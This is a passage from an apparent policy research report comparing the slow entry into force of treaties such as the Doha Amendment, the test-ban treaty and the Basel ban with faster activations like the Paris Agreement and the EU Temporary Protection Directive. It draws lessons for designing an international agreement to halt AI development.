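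The European Union was also slow to accept the amendment. It approved the amendment on 13 July 2015, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the entry into force* (2020), but did not deposit its acceptance until 21 December 2017. The Union and its members had agreed to meet their targets jointly, and Italy and Poland declared that their obligations could take effect only once the Union and all its members had deposited their acceptances. Twenty-two members deposited theirs between 14 November and 21 December 2017. Poland was the last to do so, in September 2018.

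The acceptance dates in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) make it possible to compare these causes. The table shows when the parties would have met other thresholds if their acceptance dates had stayed the same.

| Rule for entry into force | Date met | States with targets that had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 parties, as for several Montreal Protocol amendments | 14 November 2014 | 2 |
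| 55 parties | 30 November 2015 | 6 |
| Three-quarters of the states with targets | 21 December 2017 | 33 |
| 144 parties (the actual rule) | 2 October 2020 | 34 |

The high number of acceptances required explains the last three years of the delay. The first five had more to do with slow acceptance by the states that had targets, most of them European.

The Union's late deposit did not directly delay entry into force, because all its members had accepted two years before Nigeria did. But it may have discouraged other governments, which could see that the main participants were in no rush. A lower threshold would have helped less than it seems, because an amendment in force in November 2014 would have bound only Monaco and Norway to a target.

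### Acting before the amendment was in force

Negotiators in Doha knew that the amendment would take effect late, and they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Many developing countries wanted states to apply the limits provisionally from 1 January 2013. Some of their delegates told Chee that without this legal basis the cuts would be voluntary. Australia, speaking for a group that included Japan, Russia and Norway, replied that provisional application was impossible for some governments. A month earlier, in a statement reproduced by the United Nations, Australia had explained that its parliament scrutinizes treaties before ratification, and that provisional application would make them binding before that scrutiny.

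The final decision allowed a party to notify the United Nations that it would apply the amendment provisionally. Any other party would carry out its commitments from 1 January 2013 "in a manner consistent with" its national law and procedures.

According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, a state that agrees to apply a treaty provisionally is legally bound to carry it out, unless the states have agreed otherwise. But no state has to agree, and the procedure is not meant to bypass national approval. The table of participants in the United Nations' *Amendement de Doha au Protocole de Kyoto* lists only acceptances, which suggests that governments made little or no use of provisional application.

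The European Union relied on its own law instead. It announced in Doha that it would apply the new limits immediately, regardless of ratification. When it finally deposited its acceptance, it declared that the binding laws needed to meet its target were "already in force". Its members therefore had legal duties to cut emissions throughout the period, but only under European law, which countries outside the Union could not enforce.

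The Union easily met its target. Its emissions were more than 20 percent below 1990 levels before the pandemic and roughly 30 percent below in 2020. But it had already pledged a 20 percent cut outside the protocol, so its compliance is weak evidence that states would obey a demanding limit before it became international law. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had targets in the amendment but never accepted it.

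### Why Paris was faster

States adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 55 parties responsible for at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike Kyoto's threshold, this one counted developing countries' emissions, and no single country emitted enough to block it.

Governments ratified the Paris Agreement quickly mainly because it committed them to little. Each state sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It must also take measures aimed at meeting the target and report its progress, but it has no legal duty to succeed.

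Governments had tried this approach at the Copenhagen conference in 2009, where a small group of countries drafted an accord under which states listed their own pledges. Many people saw the conference as a failure, but a negotiator argues in an account published by IIED (2021) that the failure was mainly procedural, because the drafters had excluded most parties, and that the accord pointed the way to the Paris Agreement.

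The weaker duties also allowed the United States, whose absence had hurt Kyoto, to join. In the last hours in Paris, the American delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in the clause on rich countries' targets. President Obama could then accept the agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, joined the agreement together in September 2016.

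Governments also hurried because they feared that Donald Trump, who was promising to abandon the agreement, would win the American election on 8 November. The European Union deposited its ratification of Paris in October 2016, when only seven of its 28 members were ready, and this brought the agreement over its threshold. The Union had still not accepted the Doha Amendment, and its speed over Paris suggests that this delay was partly a choice.

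The Paris Agreement's lower threshold of 55 parties mattered less, because the Doha Amendment took almost three years to collect 55 acceptances and would have been much slower than Paris even under that threshold.

### Whether Paris set a binding limit

The Paris Agreement took effect eleven months after governments adopted it, but it does not legally require states to meet their emissions targets. That period is therefore not comparable with the 15 years and 7 months between the adoption of the climate convention and the start of Kyoto's first binding limits. Kyoto's last limits ended in 2020, and governments have not agreed on any for later years, so nearly 35 years after they adopted the convention, no agreement under it sets a binding limit on any country's current emissions.

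Paris brought in countries that Kyoto's limits had never covered, including China and India, and probably could not have done so with binding targets. But it leaves other states with no legal claim when a government drops its target. The United States pledged a new cut in 2024 and abandoned it under the next president. Harlan (2026) reports in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* that the United Nations now estimates the world will warm by 2.6 degrees this century if the other countries keep their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than a comparable estimate a year earlier.

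An AI agreement modeled on the Paris Agreement might enter into force within a year and include all the leading powers. But each government would choose its own ceiling on training, and none would be legally obliged to stay below it.

### The American withdrawals

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Takes effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (first exit) | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Rejoined on 19 February 2021 |
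| Paris Agreement (second exit) | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Outside |
| Climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still a party |

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement allows a state to give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that state for three years, and the state must then wait another year to leave. President Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017 but could not complete it until November 2020, the day after the election in which he lost the presidency. His successor, Joe Biden, applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again thirty days later, after three and a half months outside the agreement.

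The second US withdrawal was faster because the three-year waiting period had already passed. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) dates the notice to a week after Trump returned to office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the only country ever to announce it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then the country keeps its general duties under the convention, but it sent no official delegation to the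 November 2026 climate conference in Turkey. American lawmakers who attended promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

### Leaving the framework

Returning will be harder after February, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to take the country back into the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but American lawyers disagree about whether that vote would still be enough for the country to rejoin.

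The same link applies to leaving. Under Article 25(3) of the convention, a state that withdraws from it also withdraws from any protocol it has joined. Article 28(3) of the Paris Agreement applies the same rule to that agreement, which is not called a protocol. A state can, however, leave a protocol and stay in the convention. These clauses have no immediate effect on the United States, which has already left Paris and never joined Kyoto.

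The clause can, however, let a state bypass a protocol's own restrictions on leaving. When Trump announced the first Paris withdrawal in 2017, the convention's three-year waiting period had expired two decades earlier. He could have given a year's notice under the convention and left both treaties by the middle of 2018, more than two years before he actually left Paris. Strict exit rules in a halt protocol would be of little use if a state could avoid them by leaving the framework convention.

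## Agreements completed in advance and left inactive, 1945 to 2026

The Doha Amendment was inactive for just over eight years, but governments have left some other finished agreements unused for much longer.

| Agreement | Adopted | Status while inactive | Activated | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces for the UN Security Council | June 1945 | In force, but the duty depends on further agreements | Never | 81 years so far |
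| Basel ban on waste exports | September 1995 | Not in force | December 2019 | 24 years 2 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | Not yet | 30 years so far |
| EU Temporary Protection Directive | July 2001 | In force, awaiting a decision | March 2022 | 20 years 7 months |
| International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression | June 2010 | In force for some states, but the court could not use it | July 2018 | 8 years 1 month |
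| WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | Not open for signature | Not yet | 1 year 6 months so far |

An agreement can go unused for years without having failed. EU governments wrote their directive for emergencies, so its speed is better judged by the eight days they took to activate it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The test-ban treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. India objected to the text, and the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons, calls this unusual because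 until then the Geneva conference had normally adopted such treaties itself.

Supporters could avoid the consensus rule for adoption, but the text contained a similar obstacle to entry into force. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. According to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty, negotiators named every state that had formally taken part in the conference's 1996 session and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good unless India, Israel and Pakistan did too. India regarded the ratification rule as an attempt to force it into a treaty it had rejected.

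Each of the 44 states can therefore block the treaty by withholding ratification, as nine currently do. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 35 of the 44 listed states have ratified, 29 of them by the end of 2000. Indonesia ratified in February 2012, and no other listed state has ratified since. States outside the 44 have continued to join, most recently Tonga, which became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Their ratifications do not bring entry into force any closer.

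If the treaty had needed ratification by any 44 states, it would have entered into force in February 2000. It would have bound Britain and France, but not the United States, Russia or China.

### Building the monitoring network without the treaty

The test-ban treaty requires its verification system to be working when the treaty enters into force, which gave signatories a reason to start building it at once. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, and its secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. Every signatory belongs to the commission, whether or not it has ratified the treaty, so the United States, China and Russia can all take part in the verification system even though the ban does not yet bind them.

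The plan includes 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and, in some cases, for radioactive gases that can leak from an underground test. The first three methods can locate an explosion, and radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear.

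The secretariat sets up each station with its host country and certifies it once it meets the technical requirements. The station then sends data over a closed network to a centre in Vienna. Analysts there process the data and pass the measurements and their findings to the signatories. About 2,000 authorised users in 153 states have access. The organisation leaves governments to decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

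Stations also need a legal basis in the countries that host them. The commission has signed agreements with 50 of the 89 host states, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The agreements exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties, for example, so that spare parts are not held at the border.

All this has cost about $3.15 billion since 1997, around 80 percent of it for verification. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, and eight more stations were installed but not yet certified. It employed 325 people on fixed-term contracts.

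North Korea's nuclear explosions have been the network's clearest tests. In 2006, analysts used detections from 22 seismic stations to narrow the site of the first explosion to an area of 880 square kilometres. In 2017, they used detections from 189 stations to narrow the site of the sixth to 109 square kilometres. The 2017 explosion was much larger, so the new stations explain only part of the improvement.

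One of the network's two main weaknesses while the treaty is not in force is that nobody can demand an on-site inspection. The secretariat has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and arranged another in Namibia for 2026, but it cannot send a team to the site of a suspected test. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An inspection would matter most in a dispute over a smaller explosion. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which both deny.

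The other weakness is funding. The commission had collected about 84 percent of the contributions due for 2025 by the end of that year, down from around 95 percent the year before, and only 104 states had paid in full. Members froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although equipment at many stations needs replacing. By August 2026, funding problems were threatening the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

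No signatory has announced a nuclear test since signing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but none of them had signed. The treaty does not deserve all of the credit, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing by the end of 1992, before negotiations on it began. The restraint may also be weakening, since both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Still, signatories have paid for a working verification system for almost three decades without the treaty being in force, so states can build the means to verify a ban before it takes effect.

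### The waste-export ban and the dispute over counting

In September 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted the Ban Amendment. It prohibits Liechtenstein and members of the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from exporting hazardous waste to any other country. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, but the convention did not make clear which parties to count.

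The threshold could be based on the 87 states that belonged to the Basel Convention when the amendment was adopted, which would make it 66, or on all the states that belonged at the time of each new acceptance. The UN's lawyers chose the second method in 2004, according to the advice published by the convention's secretariat. The convention had 159 parties by then, so the threshold was 120, and it would rise as more states joined, making the amendment harder to bring into force.

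The lawyers were applying the UN's usual practice for unclear treaties, and in 2007 they confirmed that the parties could agree on a different counting method. The parties did so in 2011, after an initiative led by Indonesia and Switzerland. Their decision, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, counts only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted. To reassure opponents, it also states that this interpretation does not compel anyone to ratify.

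It still took eight more years to reach 66 ratifications. The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) identifies Croatia's ratification as the last one needed, and the ban took effect on 5 December 2019. By then 97 states had ratified, including about 30 that had joined the convention too late to count toward the 66. Under the lawyers' method, the threshold would have been 141 of 187 parties, and the ban would still have been 44 ratifications short.

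Many governments did not want the ban, so the dispute over counting explains only part of the delay. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) lists the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Russia, India and Brazil among those that had not ratified the amendment, which does not bind them. Other governments did not wait for it to take effect. Many rich countries had already banned exports under their own laws, and many developing countries had banned imports. The EU later took the same approach to its Doha targets, acting on them before they were in force.

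### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign

The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left one of its hardest subjects to an annex. Until they adopt the annex, no government can sign the agreement. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The annex would set up a system in which countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and, in return, get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would have to offer the WHO a target of 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries want firm guarantees of these benefits before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries worry about the burden on companies and delays to research.

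Governments planned to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2026 but did not. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, who would supervise it, and what laboratories and sequence databases would have to do (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some delegates said there was no reason to rush. At the start of November, France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

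Even if governments meet the deadline, they will have taken two years after adoption just to open the agreement for signature. The agreement would impose no duties on anyone if a pandemic began now.

### Forces for the Security Council

The UN Charter, unlike the test-ban treaty, entered into force within months of being signed, in October 1945. Under Article 43, member states promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council when it called for them. Special agreements between the Council and its members were to set the size and type of these forces, and each state would have to ratify its own agreement. Members had therefore accepted a general duty, but they did not have to provide any soldiers until they had negotiated these agreements.

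The Council gave the first part of the job to a committee of military chiefs from its five permanent members. In April 1947 the committee produced 41 draft articles, but its members agreed on only 25. The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute equal forces of each kind. The others preferred contributions of comparable overall value, which would have let the United States supply far more ships and aircraft. The members also disagreed on where to base the forces and how soon to withdraw them after an operation. By the summer of 1948 the committee had told the Council that it could make no more progress.

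No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, so the Council has relied on troops that governments choose to send. It did so when it recommended in 1950 that members help South Korea, and again in 1990 when it authorised a coalition to use force to free Kuwait. UN peacekeeping missions also depend on troops that governments volunteer. These substitutes made it easier to leave Article 43 unused, but the main reason it went unused was that the permanent members had become rivals before they could settle the details.

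### Prosecuting aggression

The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, listed aggression among the court's crimes, but the court could not prosecute it until members agreed on a definition and on conditions for prosecuting it. They agreed on both in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. The crime covers leaders who plan or carry out an attack by one state on another that clearly violates the UN Charter.

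The Kampala amendments set two conditions for activation. Thirty members had to ratify them, and then members had to decide to activate them, by at least a two-thirds majority, after 1 January 2017. Palestine's ratification met the first condition in 2016. Members were due to make the decision at a meeting in New York in December 2017.

By then they disagreed about whom the court could prosecute. Suppose a member state that has not ratified the amendments invades one that has. Some governments thought the court could prosecute the invader's leaders unless the invader had formally opted out beforehand. Others, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, thought it could do so only if both states had ratified. Kress, who had advised the German delegation on the subject for years, gives a detailed account of the negotiations in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression*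 (2018).

More than 30 delegations wanted to activate the jurisdiction and leave the question to the judges. Others suggested a compromise in which any state worried about prosecution could exempt itself by adding its name to a list. Britain and France rejected this and demanded that every member accept the narrower reading. Supporters of the broader reading could have called a vote, but they gave in because they feared that outvoting two major powers on such a sensitive matter would damage the court.

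The agreement then nearly collapsed over where to put one paragraph, which restated that the court's judges are independent and was included as a small consolation for the losing side. France wanted to move it to the preamble, and Switzerland objected. France and Britain then let it stay where it was, and members adopted the decision by consensus soon after midnight on 15 December.

*Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2017) started that jurisdiction on 17 July 2018. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court cannot prosecute aggression committed by nationals of a member that has not ratified the amendments, or on that member's territory. At the time, only about 35 of the court's 123 members had ratified. States outside the court, including Russia, were already exempt, so the court could not charge Russian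 leaders with aggression after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Security Council could refer the case, but Russia can veto a referral.

Supporters tried to close some of these gaps in July 2025. According to Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025), a minority that included France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan resisted, and members postponed the proposal. The ICC Assembly of States Parties scheduled a 2027 meeting to review progress and a 2029 special session to reconsider the amendment.

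The decision to activate thus became another negotiation, in which opponents could demand concessions they had not secured in 2010. They had more leverage this time because supporters had waited seven years and did not want to leave New York without activation.

### Temporary protection in the European Union

The wars in Bosnia and Kosovo drove large numbers of refugees into the European Union in the 1990s, and each country handled them differently. In July 2001 EU governments adopted the Temporary Protection Directive so that they could respond together next time. It lets the EU give a whole group of displaced people the right to live and work in its member states, and access to housing, schools and medical care, without first examining each person's asylum claim. Countries had to write these rules into national law by the end of 2002.

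The European Commission must propose activating the directive, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, must find by a qualified majority that there is a "mass influx" of displaced people. Under current rules, a qualified majority is usually 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The directive doesn't specify how many people make a mass influx, so governments have wide discretion.

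For two decades, the European Commission and EU governments chose not to activate temporary protection. Italy and Malta asked for it in 2011, when people were fleeing unrest in North Africa, but the Commission and other governments thought there were too few arrivals. In 2015, more than a million people reached Europe by sea, many of them from Syria, and the Commission again did not propose activation. Governments were bitterly divided over how to share responsibility for refugees, and some feared that offering protection would encourage more people to come.

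Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. EU interior ministers discussed the Temporary Protection Directive three days later, and the Commission proposed activating it on 2 March. The ministers agreed unanimously the next day and formally adopted the decision on 4 March, with immediate effect. By then, more than a million people had fled Ukraine. In 2025 the Council extended temporary protection to March 2027.

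Ministers did change some of the terms, but this took only hours, unlike the dispute over aggression. They let countries apply national rules instead of the directive's to certain non-Ukrainian long-term residents of Ukraine. They also agreed not to apply a provision that could have required a country to take back people who moved on to another member state.

### Why the directive was faster

EU law gave governments several advantages that an ordinary treaty would not. By ratifying the EU's founding treaties, member states had already agreed to be bound by Council decisions. They did not have to ratify the 2022 decision, and a majority could have imposed it on a reluctant minority. Denmark, which has an opt-out from this area of EU law, was the exception and passed its own legislation. The other countries had national rules in place, and if one failed to apply them, the Commission could take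 it to the EU's Court of Justice.

The order of the votes also helped. Asylum laws still needed unanimity in 2001, so every participating government had consented to the directive, and activating it then took only a majority. A standby halt treaty could copy this sequence, but it would lack an equivalent of the EU's institutions unless states created one.

In the other cases, activation needed more consent from individual states. All 44 states on the test-ban list must ratify, and the Security Council needed a new agreement with each country that was to supply troops. The waste ban needed 66 acceptances. The aggression case is closer to the EU's, because members could have activated the jurisdiction by vote. They were unwilling to outvote Britain and France, which effectively gave each a veto.

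The voting rule made a quick decision possible, but activation also depended on whether governments wanted it. The same directive, with much the same procedure, was available in 2011 and 2015, and governments did not use it. When they finally activated it, they were unanimous and did not need the majority rule.

EU governments had good reasons to activate the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa for up to 90 days, so they would have come even without the directive, and national asylum offices would have faced an enormous number of individual applications. Poland and Hungary, which had fought against EU refugee quotas after 2015, were now among the first countries the refugees reached and stood to benefit from a common scheme. Public sympathy for Ukraine was also strong. Activation solved a problem that governments already had, whereas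 the test ban would take away a military option and the waste ban would end a trade that some countries wanted to keep.

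## What researchers concluded about starting with a framework

Governments took a little over four years to get from a framework convention to a binding limit on ozone-depleting chemicals, but more than fifteen for greenhouse gases. Researchers disagree about how much the framework affected either result. Some argue that a general treaty builds the trust and knowledge governments need before they will accept limits, while others argue that it lets governments delay them.

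### The intervals compared

Three other treaty systems, on air pollution, biodiversity and tobacco, followed the same two steps. The table lists them with the weapons, ozone and climate treaties. Each total is the sum of the rounded intervals.

| Framework and protocol | Framework adoption to protocol adoption | Protocol adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to first binding limit | Total |
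|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, original protocols | Same day | 3 years 2 months | None | 3 years 2 months |
| Weapons, blinding lasers | 15 years | 2 years 10 months | None | 17 years 10 months |
| Ozone, Montreal | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months | 6 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Climate, Kyoto | 5 years 7 months | 7 years 2 months | 2 years 10 months | 15 years 7 months |
| Air pollution, sulphur | 5 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | 5 years 4 months | 13 years 2 months |
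| Biodiversity, Cartagena | 7 years 8 months | 3 years 7 months | None | 11 years 3 months |
| Tobacco, illicit trade | 9 years 6 months | 5 years 10 months | None | 15 years 4 months |

European and North American states adopted their air pollution convention in November 1979. In July 1985 they added a protocol that required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join it. Protocols on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds followed, and in 1999 governments adopted a single protocol covering several pollutants, as Bodansky and Diringer recount.

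The Convention on Biological Diversity dates from May 1992, and its parties adopted the Cartagena Protocol on living modified organisms in January 2000. Since the protocol took effect in September 2003, exporters have needed the importing country's consent before first shipping organisms such as genetically modified seed for planting. The protocol does not cap the trade, so it is a weaker limit than a cut in emissions.

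The WHO allowed for protocols from the start of its work on a tobacco convention, which governments adopted in May 2003. The American Society of International Law's briefing *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* names advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability among the expected subjects of protocols. Of these, only illicit trade has led to a protocol. Governments adopted it in November 2012, and it took effect in September 2018. It requires manufacturers, importers and exporters to hold licences.

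The median total is 14 years 3 months, excluding the weapons protocols that states adopted together with their framework. Ozone is the only one of the six that took less than eleven years. In every case except climate, governments took longer to agree on a protocol than to bring it into force. The table also makes the method look better than it is, because it includes only protocols that governments finished. It leaves out tobacco advertising, for example, where they still have not finished one after 23 years.

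### The case for a general treaty first

Bodansky and Diringer think governments accept strict duties only from institutions that have earned their trust, and their fullest example is trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in the 1940s as a record of tariff deals among 23 countries. It applied only provisionally and had no formal organisation or procedure for settling disputes. Members added these over the following decades, and in 1994, almost half a century after GATT began, they agreed to set up the World Trade Organization, which can issue binding rulings.

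An institution can also gain power without a new treaty. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, originally had no system for dealing with violations. In 1979 its members created a standing committee, which later began recommending that they suspend trade with persistent violators, although the treaty does not specifically provide for this. But CITES had restricted trade in listed species from the start, so it is weaker evidence that institutions set up without such limits will later acquire them.

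Villalobos and Maas give another reason for starting with a framework, from the legal scholar Timothy Meyer. A framework makes it harder for states to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue, so each member can count on a place in later talks. This may matter most to smaller states, which powerful ones could otherwise leave out. Setting up a framework early also saves governments from having to build institutions after something has gone wrong, when they may have no time.

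Climate policy since 2010 offers a partial test of the experience-building argument. Bodansky and Diringer wrote that year that the climate regime had stalled partly because it had moved to binding targets before its members trusted one another. They advised governments to record voluntary pledges, build a system for checking them, and let binding commitments follow as confidence grew. The Paris Agreement put much of this advice into practice. Sixteen years later, the binding commitments have not followed, and the United States is leaving the convention. Bodansky and Diringer set no deadline, so this does not refute them. But the trust they hoped for has been slow to develop, and a halt on AI development might be needed sooner.

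### The case that frameworks postpone limits

Lawrence Susskind, who studies negotiation at MIT, criticised the two-step method in the 1990s for drawing out negotiations. Politicians could take credit for a vague first treaty while postponing the hard decisions. Villalobos and Maas add that some governments treat a framework's minimum duties as all they have to do.

Villalobos and Maas summarise Matz-Lück's objection that if governments need a framework, they are probably already deadlocked, so any protocol with specific duties will be slow and difficult to negotiate. This leads to different advice from Susskind's. Governments could reach limits sooner by skipping the framework if it causes the delay itself, but if it is only a sign of deadlock, skipping it would leave them just as divided and without a treaty.

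The ozone and climate negotiations fit Matz-Lück's account better, because in both cases governments settled for a framework after failing to agree on limits. Similarly, in United Nations talks on business and human rights, a framework came up as an alternative to the conventional treaty that states were already negotiating. According to Völkerrechtsblog, some people see a framework as a distraction from a binding treaty, while others see it as a more realistic way to protect human rights.

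Scott Barrett's argument about incentives applies whatever form a treaty takes, and the political scientist George Downs reasons similarly. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) gives the example that deterring a state from breaking an environmental treaty takes a larger penalty if breaking it would save $20 million than if it would save $2 million. It seems to follow that states' compliance when they have little to gain from a violation is poor evidence that they will comply when they have much to gain, which is a problem for the idea that easy first steps build trust. Downs also cites Barrett's finding that states have less incentive to punish violators as membership grows. A treaty that starts with nearly every state may therefore be especially hard to enforce.

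Downs also suspects that vague wording is often deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree may choose an ambiguous phrase so they can still announce a treaty. When they later try to make the phrase precise, they are likely to have the same disagreement.

Downs gives a different account of the history of trade. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and violations were common, such as US restrictions on sugar imports and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus. Under the 1994 agreement, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, and retaliation is much easier to authorise. Downs says the negotiating record gives every indication that governments would not have accepted the deal without these changes. Trust and enforcement both increased over the period, so the trade case cannot show which of them allowed governments to go further.

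### Whether shallow treaties become deep

Downs and his colleagues compared treaties that started broad and undemanding with treaties that started small and strict. Downs reported the results in 1998 and published a fuller article with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in 2000. The researchers began with 50 environmental agreements from a UNEP register, all in force and signed by the United States.

Fourteen of the agreements had all the features that advocates of gradual growth recommend. Nearly every state concerned could take part, the first duties were soft, decisions needed near-unanimity, and there was no coercive enforcement. Seven others started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states over time.

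The researchers measured an agreement's depth by how much it changed states' behavior, comparing conditions at signing with later published accounts of its effects. By this measure, the median broad agreement had achieved significantly less than the median small one, and nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of members.

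Agreements that started small grew their membership by an average of 308 percent, so a treaty with ten founders would have ended up with about 41 members. This counts against the fear that strict rules written by a few states will put off the rest. However, the average covers only seven treaties, so one or two that grew quickly could account for much of it.

The researchers also scored all 50 agreements for enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under national law. Depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. States evidently tend to attach enforcement to more demanding agreements, but a correlation cannot show that enforcement made those agreements work.

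Downs calls the depth measure crude, and it can understate or overstate a treaty's effect. If a treaty held pollution steady when it would otherwise have doubled, the measure would show no change. If pollution fell because an economy collapsed, as Russia's emissions did in the 1990s, a treaty might get credit for a fall it did not cause. The sample also leaves out agreements that never entered into force and those the United States refused to sign. The study measured how far states had changed their behaviour, not how long they took to reach a first binding limit, so it is better evidence on whether shallow treaties deepen than on whether frameworks are slow.

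Downs recommends starting small only when the founding members would gain enough from their agreement even while others stay out. That is less likely in security or human rights, where the states that refuse to join may be the ones that matter. An AI halt would not meet this condition if it left out a country with leading developers. But only a few countries have such developers, so a small agreement that included all of them could meet it.

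### Hard problems and slow protocols

Governments do not choose treaty forms at random. Suppose they write limits into the first treaty when nearly everyone agrees, and choose a framework whenever a third of them object. They would then take longer to agree on limits for problems that start with a framework, even if the treaty's form had no effect. This selection problem affects the seven rows in the table above. It also affects Downs's comparison, because states that set up a small, strict treaty may already have intended to change their behaviour.

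Some international relations researchers try to explain why institutions take the forms they do. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal ask in *Rational Design* why some institutions seek almost universal membership while others restrict it, and why some cover many issues and others a single product. Thompson asks in *Rational Design in Motion* whether uncertainty led governments to make the climate regime so flexible. Researchers have also linked design to the number of states involved, disputes over how to divide benefits and burdens, and the difficulty of monitoring. Each of these conditions could lead governments to choose a framework and also slow down the protocol.

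Inexperience could have the same double effect. When the WHO began work on the tobacco convention, it had never used its power to make treaties. According to a legal history published by the United Nations, neither the WHO's secretariat nor the national delegations, made up largely of health ministry officials, had experience negotiating treaties.

Governments also copied one another. According to Bodansky and Diringer, climate negotiators chose in 1995 to follow the ozone model. The negotiators also asked their secretariat to review how existing conventions were linked to their protocols, according to the UNFCCC. Taylor and Bettcher cited environmental agreements when they argued for the same approach to tobacco in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The treaty systems are therefore not independent trials of the method. But if governments chose frameworks partly because they were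 in fashion, the choice depended less on how hard the problem was, which somewhat reduces the selection bias.

### Comparisons that separate the form from the problem

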